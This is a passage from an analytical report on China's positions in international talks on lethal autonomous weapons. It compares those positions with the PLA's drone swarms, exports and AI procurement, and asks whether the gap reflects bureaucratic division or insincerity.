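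Officials of the two governments had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they did not issue a joint statement. In 2026 the two leaders returned to the subject, reaching the Shenzhen understanding that Bessent described during the week of the Review Conference. It was broader than the Lima statement but less precise, since the decision to use a nuclear weapon is much easier to identify than the start of a "major" operation.

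The Shenzhen meeting had little visible effect on the talks in Geneva. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control over autonomous weapons but was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Agreement on the principle left open whether either country would accept a rule that others could enforce or even invoke.

### What these choices cost China

A government that makes a commitment may have to give up a weapon it wants, some freedom to develop one, money, or good relations with a partner, and one that refuses may damage its reputation. China's choices led to few losses of any kind.

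| Decision | China | United States | Visible cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague declaration, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Almost none, since the text was general and voluntary |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Declined | Endorsed | Critical headlines |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | A public commitment by Xi, but no known program affected |
| General Assembly resolution, November 2025 | Abstained | Voted against | Possibly some goodwill among the 156 supporters |
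| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Criticism shared with the United States |
| GGE elements, September 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | A broader working description than it had wanted |
| Review Conference mandate, November 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed | A general commitment that would be hard to enforce |

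None of these decisions required China to cancel a weapon, delay a test, stop an export or admit an inspector. China did contribute some money, and in den Bosch thanked it and five other countries for funding a program that brought ten delegates to the September session. This is evidence of interest in the talks, but the sum was probably trivial for a major power.

China could have endorsed the Seoul blueprint and voted for the 2025 resolution, won praise for doing so, and continued building the same weapons. Its reluctance suggests that it expected other governments to hold it to these texts, or that it cared about which forum produced them. Neither motive fits well with the idea that China will say whatever sounds good, although a government that wanted no real limits could still have both.

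## What autonomous weapons is China building and selling?

While Chinese diplomats took these positions, China's armed forces and arms makers were testing, buying and displaying a growing range of uncrewed weapons. Speeches, air shows, state television and purchasing notices show a good deal about the hardware but much less about whether a person approves each attack, a question on which most definitions of LAWS depend.

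### The evidence of 2018 and 2019

At the Xiangshan Forum in October 2018, Major General Ding spoke of catching up with foreign militaries. Zeng Yi, an executive at the state-owned weapons maker Norinco, went much further at the forum, predicting that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," he said, according to Allen's CNAS study. Ding had set a goal for the PLA as a whole and, in the passages Allen quotes, named no particular weapon. Zeng was describing a market his company hoped to supply, so his forecast is better evidence of what the industry was working toward than of any decision by the state.

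A drone maker called Ziyan was already offering something close to what Zeng described. Its Blowfish A2 is a small uncrewed helicopter that buyers could order with missiles or machine guns, and the company advertised that it could carry out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously. By 2019 Ziyan had reportedly sold it to the United Arab Emirates and was negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. That November, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy." *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania 2020) suggests he may have meant a Ziyan product. Neither Esper's warning nor the company's marketing shows that a Blowfish ever chose a target by itself.

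Kania also surveyed what the PLA had at the time. The air force flew GJ-1 and GJ-2 armed drones, which had limited autonomy that engineers could later extend. The navy was experimenting with uncrewed boats, and a state shipbuilder had unveiled one, the JARI, as a small warship for both the Chinese navy and foreign buyers. China was the world's leading exporter of medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, and one state company had opened factories for its CH-4 model in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. But she found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded any weapon that fully met the PLA dictionary's definition of an "artificial intelligence weapon."

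### What the PLA wants AI for

PLA strategists expect future wars to be contests between networks of sensors, command posts and weapons. They think the side that finds and destroys the other's critical points first will probably win, even if most of the other's forces survive. They value AI because it can search large amounts of data for those points and shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Intelligentization therefore involves the software that connects weapons as much as the weapons themselves.

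Xi has personally endorsed this program. In 2017 he told the Party Congress to accelerate intelligentization, and in July 2026 he told the Politburo to expand the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually establish an "intelligent military system," according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). He did not say that machines should decide whom to attack, but the top leadership set the general direction that the PLA and the arms makers are following.

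The war in Ukraine has made the program more urgent. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says the PLA is trying to quickly incorporate lessons about autonomous platforms into its force structure and training. The Pentagon thought China was still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need for intelligentized warfare, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

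### Drone swarms

In a drone swarm, the aircraft share information and divide the work among themselves, so one operator can direct dozens without steering each one. On March 25, 2026, Chinese state television showed the first full demonstration of a swarm system called Atlas. Each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and a full system has 96, according to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026). The launch vehicle shown bore the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned arms maker.

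SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports that the test's organizers placed three similar-looking targets in a strike zone and had one person control the drones. In the footage in CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), engineer Zhang Wei says the swarm "has autonomously identified the command vehicle" and will next strike autonomously. One drone then locks on and closes in.

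If the engineer's account is accurate, software picked out the target and guided the attack. But a person could have approved the target during the pause between those steps, and he did not say whether anyone did. The organizers also staged the test for television, so it shows little about how Atlas would perform against an enemy who hides vehicles and jams signals.

CETC has been fairly candid about the limits of its technology. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarizes an article by the company's research institute, which considers swarms of identical drones mature. The institute says these swarms can screen targets, divide up tasks and reorganize themselves after losses or broken communications. It also says that swarms mixing different kinds of vehicle are not yet ready, that small targets in cluttered surroundings remain hard to recognize,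 and that engineers are still working on tactics that adapt to an opponent. These admissions are more credible than the claims of success, because a manufacturer has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

A US Air Force think tank had reached a similar view a year earlier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the think tank considered the PLA's swarm tactics more mature than its plans for teaming drones with crewed forces, and more likely to appear in a near-term conflict, though "neither is fully realized." As of 2026, the makers of Chinese attack swarms have tested them and say some are ready, but public sources do not establish that ordinary PLA units could use them in a war.

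### Aircraft, vessels and ground robots

China showed many of its other uncrewed weapons at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. They included ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets meant to fly alongside piloted aircraft, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs. A parade shows that a vehicle exists, but not that it works or that its software has been written. For example, FlightGlobal repeats the Pentagon's description of the GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, but adds that little is known about it.

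The Zhuhai air show in December 2026 focused on cheap weapons suited to mass production. AsiaOne's *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026) describes two fast drones from the state-owned plane maker AVIC, the CS-200 and CS-500, that can drop bombs or crash into a target. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported that AVIC had designed production lines for 10,000 a year and that output could reach 100,000, though these figures are plans rather than deliveries. The drones resemble the Iranian Shahed, which usually flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch, but Global Times reported that the Chinese drones can also operate in autonomous swarms. Norinco, Zeng's company, showed armed drones as small as 20 centimeters across that can attack individual soldiers.

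Many of the exhibits were for sale. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, describes the event as a showcase for export models in particular, and reports that the maker of two large combat drones, the CH-7 and CH-9, planned to bring "operational units" of both. Another state company advertised Hongshan, a system for running drones, ground vehicles and boats together. According to Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, Hongshan's 2024 demonstrations mainly showed coordinated flight, whereas the new version uses AI to carry out several tasks with mixed vehicles. Exhibiting a system does not mean it has been sold. The Blowfish remains the best-known Chinese export that its maker advertised as able to attack autonomously, and it is still unclear how autonomous the delivered aircraft were.

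On the ground, the PLA is testing four-legged robots that scout ahead of infantry, breach obstacles and carry supplies, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China. Reuters cites state media images of armed robot dogs in military drills, but soldiers may still be controlling such robots remotely. At sea, the PLA is experimenting with autonomous underwater vehicles, but scouting and submarine tracking are at least as plausible uses as attacking ships.

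### Command software and the procurement record

Military software is rarely displayed in parades, so researchers look for it in purchasing documents. The PLA publishes some of its requests so that companies outside the traditional arms industry can bid. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), three researchers at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select the requests from a larger collection, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese originals.

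They found requests for software to support decisions at every level. Some would forecast political tension and social unrest from news and social media, and some would help commanders allocate forces. Many armies want such tools, but the PLA has a particular reason to want them, because its leaders doubt their own officers' judgment. This distrust could also slow the technology down. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), writers in the PLA's newspaper argued in November 2026 that drone warfare had become too fast for China's chain of command, while American analysts doubted that the Party would let officers decide for themselves. Leaders who won't delegate to officers may also be reluctant to delegate to machines, or they may prefer machines whose rules they can set in advance.

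The requests about targeting bear more directly on LAWS. American doctrine divides an attack into six steps:

1. Find a possible target.
2. Locate and identify it.
3. Track it.
4. Choose the weapon and the moment.
5. Attack.
6. Assess the damage.

Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. The PLA wanted software to recognize camouflaged people, track ships across several sensors, improve torpedo homing and help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter.

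Whether a weapon is autonomous depends mainly on whether a person or a machine performs the fourth and fifth steps. A program that finds a ship and shows it to an officer needs much the same recognition software as one that finds a ship and fires at it, so an outsider can't tell from a request for that software which of the two the PLA intends to build. Another request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once from over 200 miles away. One person could easily supervise 80 reconnaissance flights but could hardly give careful approval to 80 attacks in quick succession.

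The study has other limits, most of which Probasco and colleagues point out. Their collection contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons, and they left most of the material on robots and autonomous vehicles for later work. They did not count how many requests served each purpose. Readers cannot check the quotations, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, some of which will have failed.

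A request also doesn't show that anyone delivered the product. In November 2024 the PLA asked for robot dogs that would use AI to scout together and clear explosives, and Reuters could not find out whether any company had supplied them. Award notices are stronger evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. An earlier study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), used a sample of 2,857 award notices, according to CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*. But even a signed contract doesn't show whether the system worked, whether troops received it, or what they are allowed to do with it.

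### How these weapons compare with the proposed bans

No ban on autonomous weapons is in force, so these programs can only be compared with rules that China and others have proposed. The ban that China supported in 2018 would prohibit only use, so China could still build all of them.

No Chinese weapon in the public record clearly has all five traits that China listed in 2022 as marks of an unacceptable weapon. Every system described here is supposed to hit particular kinds of target, so none is indiscriminate by design. But Chinese engineers are openly pursuing something very similar to one of the other traits, "evolution." CETC lists "autonomous learning and evolution" among five core capabilities of an effective swarm, and describes fully autonomous evolution during operations as the next frontier. A swarm that learned in flight could still fall outside China's description of an unacceptable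 weapon, because it could lack one of the other traits.

China's rule for acceptable weapons, which requires that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, is harder to reconcile with its swarms. State television has shown one soldier controlling 200 drones, and according to 3DTested's *China reveals 200 strong drone swarm*, a secondhand account, the drones can keep cooperating after losing contact with the operator. The operator can't suspend them after that. The designers may have programmed the drones to break off an attack when they lose contact, but if the drones continue it, the swarm doesn't meet China's condition for acceptable weapons, even though China's ban doesn't cover it.

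A broader ban, such as one on every weapon covered by the GGE's working description of September 2026, would affect more of these programs. That description includes any weapon that picks its own targets within a class.

| System | Public status | Under China's five-trait ban | Under the broader ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-1 and GJ-2 armed drones | Fielded | Legal | Legal while an operator picks the target |
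| Atlas swarm | Tested | Legal | Banned if no one approves the specific target |
| Blowfish A2 | Advertised, reportedly exported | Legal | Banned if it can select targets by itself |
| CS-200 and CS-500 attack drones | Advertised, mass production planned | Legal | Legal when flown to fixed coordinates, banned if a swarm picks the targets |
| Armed robot dogs | Used in drills | Legal as far as is known | Cannot be judged |
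| Uncrewed jets and underwater vehicles | Displayed, some in testing | Legal as far as is known | Cannot be judged |
| Swarms that learn during a mission | Planned | Legal unless they have the other four traits | Banned if they choose targets within a class |
| AI for command decisions | Requested, some prototypes | Legal, since it is not a weapon | Legal, unless it is part of a weapon that attacks without approval |

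If the broader ban followed the blinding laser protocol, China could go on developing an autonomous Blowfish but could not sell it abroad.

Many entries in the table contain an "if" because a weapon's autonomy depends on its software and orders. Kania noted that autonomy is hard to judge from a weapon's appearance. The same drone may wait for approval on one mission and attack by itself on the next, and a software update can add the second option without changing the airframe. Published rules would help a little, but in 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." Chinese defense leaders have publicly committed to human control over weapons, according to the Taipei Times (2025), but one can't tell from such a general commitment whether the operator of an Atlas swarm has to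 approve a target before the drones attack it.

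## Do China's diplomats and its military disagree?

China could call for limits on military AI while building it without anyone lying, if different parts of the state made the two policies. Diplomats in Geneva could want limits on autonomous weapons while officers in Beijing wanted the weapons, and foreigners would see a country contradicting itself.

The political scientist Graham Allison gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison thought that explaining a government's actions by its goals, as if one person had chosen them, left out a good deal. Large organizations follow their routines even when these defeat the government's purpose. The Soviet operation in Cuba depended on secrecy, for example, but crews laid out missile sites in the pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognize them.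 Officials also see a problem differently depending on the office they hold, and they bargain with each other, often reaching a compromise that none of them planned. This account of bargaining became known as the bureaucratic politics model.

If China's policies of calling for limits on military AI and building it came from bargaining, the diplomats and the PLA would be in an active dispute. If they came from routine, the two bodies would be poorly coordinated, with each doing its usual work and nobody comparing the results. If one leadership deliberately chose both policies, the diplomats and the PLA would be following an agreed division of labor.

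### How the two policies could drift apart

China's foreign ministry and the People's Liberation Army have separate chains of command, so neither can give the other orders. Their incentives also differ, since diplomats do well if China looks responsible and avoids isolation in Geneva, while officers do well if the armed forces modernize as fast as Xi has demanded.

Few senior people have worked on both sides. Michael Swaine reports in *China's Assertive Behavior*, a series of essays on Chinese foreign policy, that 20 of the Politburo's 25 members had military experience in 1982, but that by 1997, 21 of its 24 members had none. A brief from NBR, an American research institute on Asia, also describes civilian and military elites as increasingly distinct.

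The diplomats may not know what the PLA is doing. In APLN's *China's Silence on Nuclear Arms Buildup Fuels Speculation on Motives*, a Chinese commentator writes that senior diplomats in charge of nuclear policy are not necessarily informed about the PLA's nuclear programs or its internal deliberations. Nuclear forces are unusually secret, whereas diplomats can learn about drones from air shows and state television. But they would not learn from an air show whether a drone's operator has to approve each target.

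When the two sides do clash, few people below Xi can settle the matter. In the United States, the National Security Council usually has diplomats review military actions that could upset other countries. Swaine's contacts among Chinese officials, scholars and officers told him that China had no written rules requiring such reviews. He also found no Chinese counterpart to the US secretary of defense, a civilian who oversees the military on the president's behalf. Senior officers and foreign policy officials met in Party committees called leading small groups, but these mostly advised and coordinated. The main link between the two hierarchies was the Party's general secretary, who also chaired the CMC. Swaine wrote this in 2011, the year before Xi became general secretary. Xi has since created a National Security Commission, but he also chairs it.

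The two hierarchies do share some decisions at lower levels. Military exports need approval from both the CMC and the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III*. If the authorities classed the Blowfish helicopter as a military item, its sale to the United Arab Emirates needed both approvals. That would make it hard to blame the PLA alone for the export, although the cabinet could have approved it without asking the arms control diplomats.

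Chinese officials disagree about civilian AI. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes ministries with competing interests. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees online content, favors strict rules, while the science and industry ministries generally want looser ones. Neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the details. If Xi is equally distant from the details of arms control, a position paper submitted in Geneva could contradict a weapons program for years without his learning of it. But Qiao-Franco and van Beek also found that ministries often draft and sign policies together to secure each other's support, so competition doesn't always lead to contradictory policies.

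This explanation is limited because the loose control that Swaine described mainly concerned particular acts, such as a weapons test or a warship's approach to another country's waters. Analysts often cite the 2007 anti-satellite test as an example. Swaine thought that civilian leaders decided basic strategy and the defense budget, and he saw little if any evidence that the PLA dictated policy. In the next essay of the series, Swaine (2012) thought that the military played a somewhat larger role in crises, when leaders often rely on it for intelligence.

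China's civilian leaders almost certainly know about the development of autonomous weapons, since it is a long national program rather than a single act, and Xi has publicly ordered the PLA to speed it up. But they may never have compared the program with the wording of a paper submitted in Geneva.

### The PLA's refusals

The best evidence of friction comes from a 2022 commentary for CSIS, where Gregory Allen reported that the PLA had twice refused to put AI risks on the agenda of talks with the Pentagon. He later told a US commission, in testimony titled *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, that the second refusal came at the 2021 Defense Policy Coordination Talks. He had given the PLA a presentation there on how the US military was trying to prevent AI from causing unintended attacks or escalation.

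Allen says in the same paragraph of his testimony that the PLA kept AI off the agenda and that he briefed the PLA on it, so he evidently saw no contradiction. The most likely explanation is that the agenda listed subjects both sides had agreed to discuss, and that the Americans raised AI in their own speaking time. The Chinese officers would then have heard the presentation but refused to discuss it. That is less of a snub than refusing to listen, and the PLA learned something about American practice without having to reveal anything.

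Chinese diplomats were calling for international cooperation on military AI, while the officers who would have had to join talks with the Pentagon did not want to. This fits the explanation of bureaucratic disagreement well. The officers' reluctance was understandable, because a military that believes it is behind may not want to show a rival how its systems work or where they fail.

Insincerity would explain this equally well. Leaders who wanted only the credit for seeking dialogue could let their diplomats call for it and have the PLA decline. Allen himself asked what incentive China had to take part, since it was already gaining a good reputation from the calls without any of the drawbacks of real talks, and the United States was already sharing information about its own efforts to reduce the risks.

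Poor coordination could also explain the refusal. Officers without instructions on a new subject might have refused to discuss it because any answer could have got them into trouble.

At least one PLA officer also called publicly for dialogue. Allen mentions a 2020 New York Times article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, wrote that China and the United States would almost certainly need more rules on AI and other subjects. The article was written for American readers and may not reflect what Zhou's superiors wanted, but it doesn't fit a simple division in which only diplomats want talks.

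The PLA probably does not make the final decision on such talks. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the MFA announced that China was canceling the Defense Policy Coordination Talks in protest. The leadership evidently thought it could cancel military dialogue for political reasons, so it could probably have told the PLA to discuss AI in 2021. Even if PLA officers still disliked such discussions in 2024, they didn't stop Xi from making a commitment with President Biden on nuclear weapons.

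### Competing practices

The most direct academic study of divisions within China is Qiao-Franco and Bode's *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023). They wanted to know why China repeatedly supports a ban on LAWS while defining the weapons so narrowly that the ban would exclude uses of AI that China considers beneficial. To find out, they examined what Chinese actors do in the economy, science and technology, defense, and diplomacy.

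Their method comes from a branch of international relations that studies "practices." *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023), a related study that Qiao-Franco also worked on, defines practices as patterned actions in a social context. In this view, people settle what counts as acceptable partly through what they repeatedly do. For example, if engineers keep building weapons that show the operator a list of targets and allow a few seconds for a veto, armed forces may come to regard a few seconds as enough human control, even though no government ever adopted that as a rule.

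Qiao-Franco and Bode conclude that practices in the four areas compete, producing different ideas of how much control people should keep and pushing China toward different positions on LAWS. This supports the view that China's position did not come from a single plan.

It is weaker evidence of an open disagreement, because practices can compete without the people involved arguing. A company that exports a more autonomous drone makes autonomy seem more normal, even if its managers have never heard of the GGE. The four areas also don't correspond to two opposing institutions. Economic and scientific interests can favor autonomy as strongly as military ones, and Bode and colleagues saw a strong push toward it in China "both within and beyond the military."

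Bode and colleagues also attended the GGE's meetings and did not see a clear sense of urgency among the Chinese delegates about getting a binding instrument. If the MFA were fighting the PLA for a treaty, its delegates would probably press harder in Geneva, because foreign support could strengthen their case at home. The delegates may have had instructions not to, so their manner doesn't show what they personally wanted, only that whoever instructed them was not in a hurry.

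The same study found no public Chinese law or other measure banning the development of autonomous weapons, and little information on whether the PLA was preparing its own restrictions. Chinese officials had begun to regulate civilian AI, but it was unclear whether similar restraint would spread to the military. Bode and colleagues thought China was still working out how it wanted to shape AI and autonomy. If so, indecision would explain at least some of the inconsistency.

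### What the military's spokesmen and writers say

The PLA's spokespeople repeat the diplomats' position. On November 30, 2023, a journalist asked defense ministry spokesman Wu Qian about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit military AI. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* gives his answer in Chinese and English. Wu cited Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and the position papers China had sent to the UN. He called on major countries to be prudent and said that the relevant weapons should always remain under human control.

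Another MND spokesman, Jiang Bin, said much the same on March 11, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He opposed the pursuit of "absolute military dominance" through AI, wording very close to what the MFA has used since 2021. He was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes his warning that the dystopia of *The Terminator* "could one day come true."

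These statements are good evidence that the PLA isn't challenging the policy in public, but they are little help in judging its private views. Xi had announced the initiative in October 2023, so no spokesman could have contradicted it a month later. The PLA also gave up very little by making the statements. Jiang was mainly criticizing the United States, and he objected to AI that "excessively" affects decisions in war, which doesn't rule out the command software the PLA has been trying to buy.

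Articles for military readers are more informative. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarizes two from the PLA's newspaper. In one, a naval researcher argued that people would remain essential to unmanned operations, from developing the technology to carrying out the operation. The other predicted that command would pass through a "human-in-the-loop" stage, in which a person approves each attack, before moving toward "human-on-the-loop" command, in which a person supervises the weapon and can step in.

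A human-on-the-loop weapon could meet the MFA's condition that people must be able to suspend it at any time. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, also found that China's position in the GGE fits supervision better than human approval of every targeting decision. The diplomats are therefore asking for about as much human control as a writer in the PLA's newspaper expects future weapons to have, so they and the military may disagree little on this point.

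Some PLA researchers share the worries that Chinese diplomats express. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* describes work by AI specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They asked who would be accountable if an AI-enabled weapon destroyed civilian targets by mistake, and how to write rules for unmanned vehicles when an algorithm makes the choice. They also raised the danger of a superintelligence enslaving humanity. Raising these problems does not mean that they support a treaty.

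The PLA's attitude to cyber weapons is similarly mixed. Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* reports that the PLA appears interested in cyber arms control, although its doctrine consistently favors striking first in cyber warfare. A single institution can therefore want both limits and weapons.

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, examined official, military and academic writing together. They found an active debate, but also principles that define it as a whole, including human control under the Party's leadership and the use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security. The first principle gives the PLA its own reason to support human control, because the Party couldn't stop a weapon that no one can stop.

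Xi's power over the PLA is another reason to doubt that its leaders are defying him. He has repeatedly purged senior officers, and only one general is left beside him on the CMC. But according to Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, generals increasingly worry about seeming disloyal and are therefore less willing to support politically risky initiatives such as arms control negotiations. An officer who privately favored talks on AI would have good reason to wait for Xi to propose them.

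### Who writes China's papers?

If the PLA approves China's position papers before the MFA submits them, the papers can't reflect only what the diplomats want. No drafting record is public, and the delegation issues its statements collectively, so they don't show who wrote or approved them. The evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests the military has a say.

China's papers protect things that the PLA would care about, such as the right to develop advanced weapons for legitimate defense. When the GGE discussed its draft description of LAWS, the Chinese delegate worried that it might cover missiles. A military adviser might be the first to notice such a problem, but experienced arms control diplomats might also think of it themselves, knowing what the PLA would reject.

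When a journalist asked Wu about military AI in 2023, he cited the UN papers, which would have been awkward if the PLA had objected to them.

China's November 2025 white paper rejects an AI arms race and announces further military modernization in the same sentence. *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, contrasts the white paper's language on human control with PLA doctrine, which relies on AI to speed up attacks beyond what unaided people can follow. Whoever approved the white paper probably saw some of this tension and published both positions anyway.

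Some people also work on both diplomacy and defense. According to a Carnegie Endowment biography, Lu Yin, a PLA colonel who specialized in arms control at China's National Defense University, advised the MND's foreign affairs office on diplomatic policy and belonged to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. People like her could tell the PLA what diplomats are proposing and tell diplomats what the PLA would accept, but her biography doesn't show that she worked on autonomous weapons.

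The PLA also has its own office for dealing with foreign militaries, the Office for International Military Cooperation. Jamestown Foundation's *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy* argues that the PLA still has to establish and improve this office's coordinating role. That suggests coordination has been patchy even within military diplomacy, before the MFA becomes involved.

Serving officers on a GGE delegation would be further evidence that the military takes part. But an officer might attend to advise the diplomats, monitor them or report back, so an officer's presence would not prove that the PLA had approved the text.

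### Dispute, poor coordination or division of labor

These situations look alike from outside because in each the MFA calls for limits while the PLA builds weapons. They differ in what happens inside the government and in what would probably happen if other states were about to agree to a treaty.

| Situation | What the diplomats know about the PLA's programs | Why the PLA would not discuss AI in 2021 | What would happen if a treaty came close |
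|---|---|---|---|
| Active dispute | Enough to want limits on them | Officers opposed what the diplomats wanted | Each side would try to win Xi over |
| Poor coordination | Little | Officers had no instructions on AI | The PLA would notice late, and China's position might change suddenly |
| Agreed division of labor | Enough to protect them | The leadership did not want the discussion | The diplomats would already have sought exemptions for the PLA's weapons |

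An active dispute has the least evidence behind it. No PLA officer is known to have publicly attacked the MFA's proposals on autonomous weapons, and no diplomat is known to have complained about the weapons. Party discipline would probably hide such a quarrel, so its absence from the public record proves little. Better evidence against a dispute is that the diplomats' proposals would require the PLA to give up very little. They have not sought inspections or a general ban on development, and since 2022 they have proposed a treaty ban only on weapons that hardly any commander would want.

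China's paper of April 2018 no longer backed a binding protocol, but only days later the delegation called for a ban on use, as Kania noted in Lawfare. The diplomats may have wanted more and lost the argument, which could explain the paper. But a ministry that had just lost would be unlikely to call for a ban without permission.

That episode looks more like poor coordination. A careful review of both texts should have caught the inconsistency, unless the leadership wanted it. But both texts came from the same delegation, so the confusion may have been within the MFA and had nothing to do with the PLA.

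Poor coordination has also become a weaker explanation over time. Foreign analysts have been pointing out the gap between the limits China proposes and the weapons it builds since 2018. China's arms control diplomats must have heard this complaint many times, and they have had years to report it to their superiors. If nobody has reconciled the two policies by now, someone senior is probably content to leave them as they are.

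The evidence best fits a loose division of labor between the diplomats and the military. Mako expects China's delegates to repeat familiar positions while "safeguarding room for the People's Liberation Army's AI ambitions." He infers this from their negotiating record, which is fairly consistent, and not from knowledge of their instructions. Nobody needs to have assigned these roles, because the diplomats only have to know roughly what the PLA would reject and avoid asking for it.

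If that is right, bureaucratic disagreement can explain some details, such as the contradictory statements of April 2018, but not the overall gap between what China calls for and what it builds. The same leaders would have approved or at least tolerated both policies. They might have done so to win credit for proposing limits they don't want, or because they would accept limits only once China's rivals did.

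## Is China saying one thing and intending another?

If the same leaders accepted both policies, they may not want the limits their diplomats propose. No public document or official's admission settles this. Critics infer insincerity from the wording of China's proposals, its military's activities at the time, its behavior under other agreements, and who would gain from the rules.

### A ban on weapons nobody wants

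Gregory Allen considered China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons the strongest sign in its behavior that it might be insincere. In his CNAS report, he called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and said a ban based on it would be unnecessary and useless. He thought the definition let China win favorable coverage for supporting global limits without being hypocritical, because the ban wouldn't affect the more advanced weapons it was developing.

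The argument depends on the assumption that a government that wants to stop a weapon will use a definition that covers it. The PLA's own dictionary had defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" in 2011 in terms that fit real systems, so China had a usable definition available, and its narrow wording was probably deliberate.

But Allen treats two texts as one. He writes that China supported the ban in its position paper of April 11, 2018, which contained the definition. The delegation called for the ban in a separate statement two days later, and Kania's account of that statement doesn't mention the five traits. Connecting the two texts was reasonable, since the same delegation issued them in the same week. But China didn't propose banning weapons with all five traits until 2022, so Allen's argument fits that later paper better than the texts he was writing about.

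China can reply that it published the definition in a paper that other delegations could read before they heard the call for a ban, so nobody who had read the paper would have been misled by the proposal. Kania also described the loopholes in print four days after the call.

Publishing its definition in a working paper only partly defends China against the charge of insincerity. Few people read working papers, and a headline about China backing a ban on killer robots leaves out the definition, so most people could still be misled. Even some careful readers gave China credit. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for example, knew that the ban covered only use and still listed China as a supporter.

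It is less clear that China won much praise in the press. Allen gives no examples of favorable coverage, and his footnote cites only Kania's commentary, which was skeptical. Later, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called that year's Chinese position paper "gibberish." But a few critical articles in English don't establish world opinion, and China may care more about its reputation in developing countries.

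A narrow ban could also be a sensible first step, since the worst weapons are the easiest to agree on in a body that works by consensus. The blinding laser protocol was narrow too, but armies might have used blinding lasers, unlike a weapon with all five of China's traits. China could have chosen a narrow rule that still had some effect. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit weapons whose workings and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. His ban overlaps with some of China's traits but doesn't require a weapon to have all of them.

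China may nevertheless mean exactly what it proposed. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to release fully autonomous "killer robots" on the battlefield, because it prizes central control and its leaders hesitate to give even their own people much independence. She mentioned a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. A government this sensitive to disobedient software probably does oppose a weapon that no one can stop. China would then be sincere about the ban itself, even if it let people overestimate what the ban covered.

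### Strategic ambiguity and the swarm contest

Kania described China's position in 2018 as marked by "a degree of strategic ambiguity and apparent preference for optionality." China could side with the countries that wanted a ban by supporting some version of one, while keeping its terms narrow or vague enough to go on developing almost any weapon it liked.

Unlike Allen, she also suggested that banning a tiny class of weapons could implicitly legitimize all the others, including fully autonomous ones that lacked one of the traits. The maker of a loitering munition that chooses its own targets could then tell critics that its product complied with the treaty. Such a ban could leave campaigners worse off than no ban.

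Kania connected this to the PLA's idea of "legal warfare," which means exploiting international law in a conflict. Its aims include having the better legal case, or "legal principle superiority," and restricting an adversary through law. If China's arms control proposals served these aims, they would be a way of competing with the United States. Kania saw a similar pattern in cyber policy, where China condemned American "cyber hegemonism" and called for cooperation while developing its own offensive capabilities.

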